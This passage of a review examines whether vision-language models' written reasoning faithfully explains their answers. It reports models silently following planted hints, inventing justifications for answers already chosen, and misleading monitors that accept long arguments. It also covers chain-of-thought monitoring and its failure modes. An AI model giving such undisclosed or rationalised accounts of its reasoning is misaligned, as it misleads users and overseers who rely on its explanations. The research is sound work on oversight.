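Uppaal and colleagues tried a remedy that requires no further training. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares each step of the reasoning with the image. When it finds a false description, the first model makes up to three attempts to rewrite that step and continues from the new text.

Their measure is

unfaithful perception rate = false descriptions of the image / all descriptions of the image

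Claude 4 Sonnet did the scoring. Its agreement with human annotators on false descriptions was 0.69, where 1 is perfect. The tests used four models that had already learned to reason, at least partly through reinforcement learning:

| Model and benchmark | False descriptions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |
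| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |

The method clearly reduced the number of descriptions that Claude labelled false. But the checker and the judge belong to the same model family, and their labels matched each other far better than either matched the human annotators'. The method therefore corrected almost exactly what the judge would later label false. When Uppaal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the checker instead, false descriptions on MMVP still fell to 2.1%, so the similarity between checker and judge can't explain the whole improvement. However, accuracy fell from 35.0% to 32.0%.

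Some of the higher accuracy with Claude may have come from Claude's own reading of the images. For example, on a multiple-choice question about which way a dog is facing, telling the model that "left" is wrong nearly gives away the answer. Of the 5,532 steps that the checker flagged, 2,217 still failed after three attempts.

The corrections make the claims more accurate. The model continues reasoning from the corrected step, so a correction can change the answer, but the study doesn't test whether the answer depends on that step. A correction could even make an explanation less faithful. If a misreading decided the answer, replacing it with a true sentence removes the only record of the error.

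None of these methods rewards a model for disclosing everything that influenced its answer. Suppose a user adds "I think it's Lisbon" to a photo taken in Lisbon, and the model answers from the hint but cites the tram in the photo. The claim about the tram is true, so it would pass the check by Uppaal and colleagues. The tram is relevant and the answer is correct, so the response would also receive DeFacto's full reward. Evidence-RL would give the answer little credit if it didn't depend on the tram, but it wouldn't give the model any more for mentioning the hint. To reward complete explanations, researchers would need training questions where they know that a particular cue changed the answer, as they do when they plant one.

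## What a reader or a monitor can conclude from an explanation

Training seldom rewards full disclosure, so an explanation may leave something out. How far a reader should rely on it depends on what they want it for. Someone checking a single answer needs claims they can verify, and it hardly matters whether those claims produced the answer. Someone looking for a model's shortcuts needs to know what it relied on across many answers. Assigning responsibility after an error is harder still, because it means establishing what caused one particular answer. A company monitoring a deployed system only needs the written reasoning to contain warning signs often enough to be worth reading.

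### The case against treating written reasoning as an explanation

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. A faithful explanation identifies every important cause of an output and correctly describes how those causes led to it. It can leave out minor computations.
2. Written reasoning often falls short of this.
3. The problem will probably persist, because one line of text can't follow a model's parallel computations.
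4. Researchers rely on written reasoning anyway, including in medicine and driving.
5. Nobody should therefore treat it as a sufficient explanation without testing it separately.

There is strong evidence that written reasoning often fails to reflect what a model used, including cases where a model uses a planted cue without mentioning it. It is less certain that the problem will persist. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence about parallel computation comes from small models, and they cite a test in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the older DeepSeek-V3. Estimates of how many researchers rely on written reasoning also vary with the counting method. An earlier version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), found such reliance in 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems, while the new version, which uses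 stricter categories, found it in 14 of 37. Neither the prediction nor the count affects the conclusion that if explanations are often unfaithful and a reader can't tell which ones, the reader needs some other check.

Barez and colleagues also set out what an explanation is still good for after each kind of failure:

| Failure | Example | How to detect it | What the explanation is still good for |
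|---|---|---|---|
| Justifying a biased answer | A hint supplies the answer, and the model invents a calculation that leads to it | Add or remove the hint | Actively misleading |
| Correcting an error silently | A triangle's side is 16 in one step and 13 in a later one | Look for contradictions in the text | Partly useful, since the answer is right but the stated route may be wrong |
| Taking a hidden shortcut | A proof makes a nonsensical leap but ends correctly | Measure inside the model | Useful if validated, since it is incomplete but not false |

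The table is hard to apply because a reader first has to know which failure occurred. It may also understate how misleading hidden shortcuts are. Barez and colleagues include Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition in this category, but the model said it had carried digits, which looks like a false description, not just an incomplete one. Similarly, if traces of the camera led a model to answer "Lisbon" and it cited a tram that had made no difference, the explanation would be as misleading as one that hid a hint.

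Barez and colleagues defend holding models to a higher standard than people, who also give false reasons for their choices. They argue that in critical fields, investigators can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence. They add that training can teach a model to hide its objectives, and that researchers may inspect a model's internal states in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts.

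### Incomplete reasoning as evidence

Others argue that written reasoning is informative even though it is incomplete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this case in August 2025. Barez and colleagues summarise METR's argument as saying that a reasonable explanation of a correct answer can be valuable even if the model reached the answer differently, and that on hard tasks the written steps are part of the computation.

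*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why hard tasks can require a model to write out its reasoning. Within a language model, information moves up through the layers but never back down. A result from a high layer can reach a low one only if the model writes it as a token and then processes that token as input, so any calculation with too many consecutive steps for one pass through the layers must go through the text. The researchers call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to do so, where a model could do without the text but tends to write its reasons anyway. For example, a model tricked by a malicious website may write that it is transferring money because the website told it to.

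When a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task, only some of that reasoning is guaranteed to be in the text. People might be unable to understand it, and the model could do other, more incriminating reasoning internally. Korbak and colleagues also concede that some harmful actions may need little reasoning. They recommend monitoring written reasoning only as an addition to other safety measures, and Barez and colleagues also support monitoring it. The two positions are close, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers.

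Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that monitoring does not require full faithfulness, because reasoning that omits some causes can still help a monitor predict what the model will do. They write that monitoring can fail in three ways: the text lacks the relevant information, the information is there but hard to understand, or the monitor misjudges a clear statement. They also note that recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes it uncertain how long monitoring will remain useful.

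Suppose captions sway a model's answers for 100 of 1,000 photos. Its explanations cite the caption as an influence for 40 of those 100 photos, and wrongly do so for 10 of the other 900. An explanation that cites the caption is then right 80% of the time (40 of 50). Captions also swayed 60 of the 950 answers whose explanations don't cite them, or about 6%, compared with 10% of all answers. A company that reads all the explanations would soon discover that captions sway the model's answers, but someone who reads a single explanation that doesn't mention the caption would learn very little about whether it swayed that answer.

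Reasoning can also affect a model's answer without mentioning the hint that influenced it. Zaman and Srivastava tested in other ways whether explanations that left out a hint had influenced the answer. For some models, more than half of these explanations passed one of the tests. They also found that a hint can affect the answer partly through reasoning that never mentions it. These results are good evidence against the claim that such reasoning has no effect on the answer, but they don't help a reader who needs to know about the hint.

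### Whether perception needs written steps

The argument from necessity is much weaker for perception, because a model may recognise a tram before it writes anything.

In *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues had 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, answer questions both directly and with written reasoning. Written reasoning raised average scores by 6.1% in maths, 2.9% in science and 4.9% on tasks with several images. It lowered them by 4.6% for locating objects, 4.8% for counting them and 3.3% for questions that combine an image with general knowledge. *Learning to Group and Order* (2026) reports a similar loss on six benchmarks that depend heavily on vision, where written reasoning lowered the average score from 60.2 to 54.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 61.0 to 58.7 for the 7B version. The 7B version did get better at finding small details in large photos. *Learning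 Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that even Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, which is trained to reason at length, could answer 32.1% of 1,000 sampled questions directly.

The evidence is mixed. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), a test of visual reasoning, written reasoning helped every model at every level of difficulty, and without it the open models did little better than chance. Unlike recognising a tram, some visual tasks require several steps, such as working out a latitude from the length of a shadow.

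These comparisons show when writing out reasoning improves accuracy, which is different from whether a model uses what it writes. Osaka and colleagues found that answers about photos depended on whether the model had access to the image while writing, even though the writing didn't make the answers more accurate. But when a model could have answered without the text, a reader has to rely on the model to disclose its reasons, and the tests with planted cues show that models do this unreliably.

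### Answers that settle early

In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's answer develops as it writes. They tested 18 models from the Qwen and InternVL families (12 instruct and six thinking) on multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and school science. The models used up to five reasoning steps, and the researchers measured the probability of each answer option after each step.

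Right and wrong responses diverged early. When the final answer was wrong, the probability of the wrong option usually stayed high or rose as the model wrote. The researchers also removed the step limit and recorded when each model settled on its final answer. For the instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B, the median was step 0 (before any reasoning) for right answers and step 1 for wrong ones. For the thinking version, the medians were step 6 and step 1. Much of the text in wrong responses after that point was therefore an argument for an answer the model already favoured.

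They conclude that reasoning more often reinforces an early answer than corrects it. Their measure of correction is

net gain = share of wrong first answers corrected − share of right first answers lost

The table applies it to their counts for Qwen3-VL-8B on 436 maths problems, given either with the full text or with everything inside the image:

| Version and format | Right before reasoning | Right after reasoning | Net gain |
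|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, full text | 62% | 78% | 0.48 |
| Instruct, all in the image | 35% | 58% | 0.21 |
| Thinking, full text | 29% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Thinking, all in the image | 25% | 58% | 0.35 |

These figures suggest that the written steps contributed a lot to the answers. With four options, the thinking version's accuracy was close to chance when it answered without writing anything first. This may be partly because it was trained to reason before answering, since the instruct version did much better. Both versions gained less from reasoning when all the information was in the image, which fits the idea that writing helps more with calculation than with perception. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues write that instruct models gained most in that format, but the counts for this instruct model show the opposite.

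A written argument may reveal little about where an error began, as one example shows. In a diagram of two crossing lines, the angle marked 2 is opposite an angle of 50 degrees, so it is also 50 degrees. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B favoured that answer before it wrote anything. It switched to favouring 130 degrees after writing its first sentence, which only restated the problem. It then wrote that the two angles lie next to each other and must add up to 180 degrees. That mistaken claim can't have caused the switch, because the switch came first.

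### Detecting a misleading hint from the reasoning

The researchers also tested whether a monitor could detect the influence of a hint by reading the reasoning. They used maths problems printed entirely inside the image and added a sentence of text that pointed to a wrong answer. The sentence was a Stanford professor's opinion, the user's own guess, a line of debugging output, or a claim that the model had bribed someone for the solution. They kept only problems that a model usually got right without a hint, so the image was sufficient. From ten responses with the hint and ten without, they calculated

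effect = P(hinted answer with the hint) − P(hinted answer without it)

All the hints except the debugging line consistently swayed the four Qwen models in this experiment, and the professor's hint swayed them more than the user's.

Another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, then acted as the monitor. In one task, it received the hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. In the other, it received no information about a hint and judged whether the reasoning relied on the image. The second task is closer to real use, where a reader seldom knows which cue to suspect.

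The two instruct models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 32B, mentioned the hints less often, so the monitor did worse when it looked for the hint. It did better when it judged reliance on the image, because their short explanations made contradictions easy to spot. In one explanation, the 7B model calculated an angle of 55 degrees, wrote that this wasn't an option, and chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

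The pattern reversed for the two thinking models, Qwen3-VL 8B and 32B. They mentioned the hints more often, but a monitor that didn't know about them tended to accept the models' long arguments as based on the image. In one case, the 32B model correctly worked out a length from the diagram, checked it, and then gave the professor's answer because it had supposedly been told to. The monitor still judged that the answer relied on the image.

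In that case, the information was in the text and the monitor misjudged it. The monitor's instructions said that an answer contradicting the observations should count as not relying on the image. A careful person would probably have noticed the contradiction. Other monitors also had difficulty with this task. InternVL3-38B scored lower than Qwen, and GPT-5.4 Mini did about as well as Qwen in a smaller test.

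The instruct models' use of hints became easier to detect when the researchers removed the standard chat formatting. The researchers suspect that training for chat makes models less likely to mention that they used a hint. Moving a hint into the image usually changed little, but the debugging line, which had little effect as text, swayed most of the models when it appeared in the image.

### An investigator with a completed form

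Suppose an investigator has a photo of a missing person on a street, and a model fills in a form placing the street in Lisbon, citing a tram, tiled façades and a shop sign. The investigator can zoom in on the sign and compare the street with maps and street-level pictures. If the windows, kerbs and lamp posts match, the location is right regardless of how the model found it. For this purpose, METR's argument holds, and the form is useful as a list of leads.

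If no matching street turns up, the form is much weaker evidence. The model could have written several entries to fit a city it had already chosen, so entries that all point to Lisbon may not be independent clues. The model also may not flag that the photo is inadequate. When Jin and colleagues covered key details of images with mosaics, reasoning models expressed more doubt but rarely declined to answer.

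The investigator can test for some hidden influences without special tools by submitting the photo in a new conversation with no caption, covering the sign, and asking several times. If the answer consistently changes without the caption, the caption probably mattered. This won't rule out every other cue, and traces of the camera would be especially hard to isolate.

If the police search the wrong house because of the form, its entries can help establish who should have noticed the mistake. An invented shop sign, for instance, shows that nobody compared the form with the photo. But the form can't establish why the model chose that address. To find that out, someone would have to change one cue at a time, which requires the original photo, the full prompt and the same version of the model.

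### A radiologist with a generated rationale

A radiologist can check whether each finding in a rationale is visible on the scan and whether the diagnosis follows from the findings. Barez and colleagues describe a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook knowledge. They accept that this explanation could help a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis, but warn that it could also lead to too much trust and hide systematic errors.

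The rationale helps least with findings it leaves out. If it correctly describes the left lung but never mentions a nodule in the right one, the radiologist has no false statement to catch. They still have to read the whole scan, preferably before they read the rationale, which can direct their attention elsewhere. They also have no equivalent of a street map to check the answer against, and may need a biopsy or a later scan to confirm a diagnosis.

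A radiologist can't tell from a sound explanation whether the model used the scan or the referral note. Moll and colleagues found that explanations of chest X-rays rarely identified what had influenced the answer. The argument from necessity gives little reason to trust an explanation when the model only has to recognise a single abnormality. It may apply better when the model has to combine measurements from several scans, since written reasoning helped most models with tasks involving more than one image.

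The hospital is better able to look for shortcuts because it can rerun past cases without the referral note, or with a scan from a patient who has a different disease. If the diagnosis often stays the same after the scan changes, the hospital shouldn't use the model to read scans, however convincing its rationales are.
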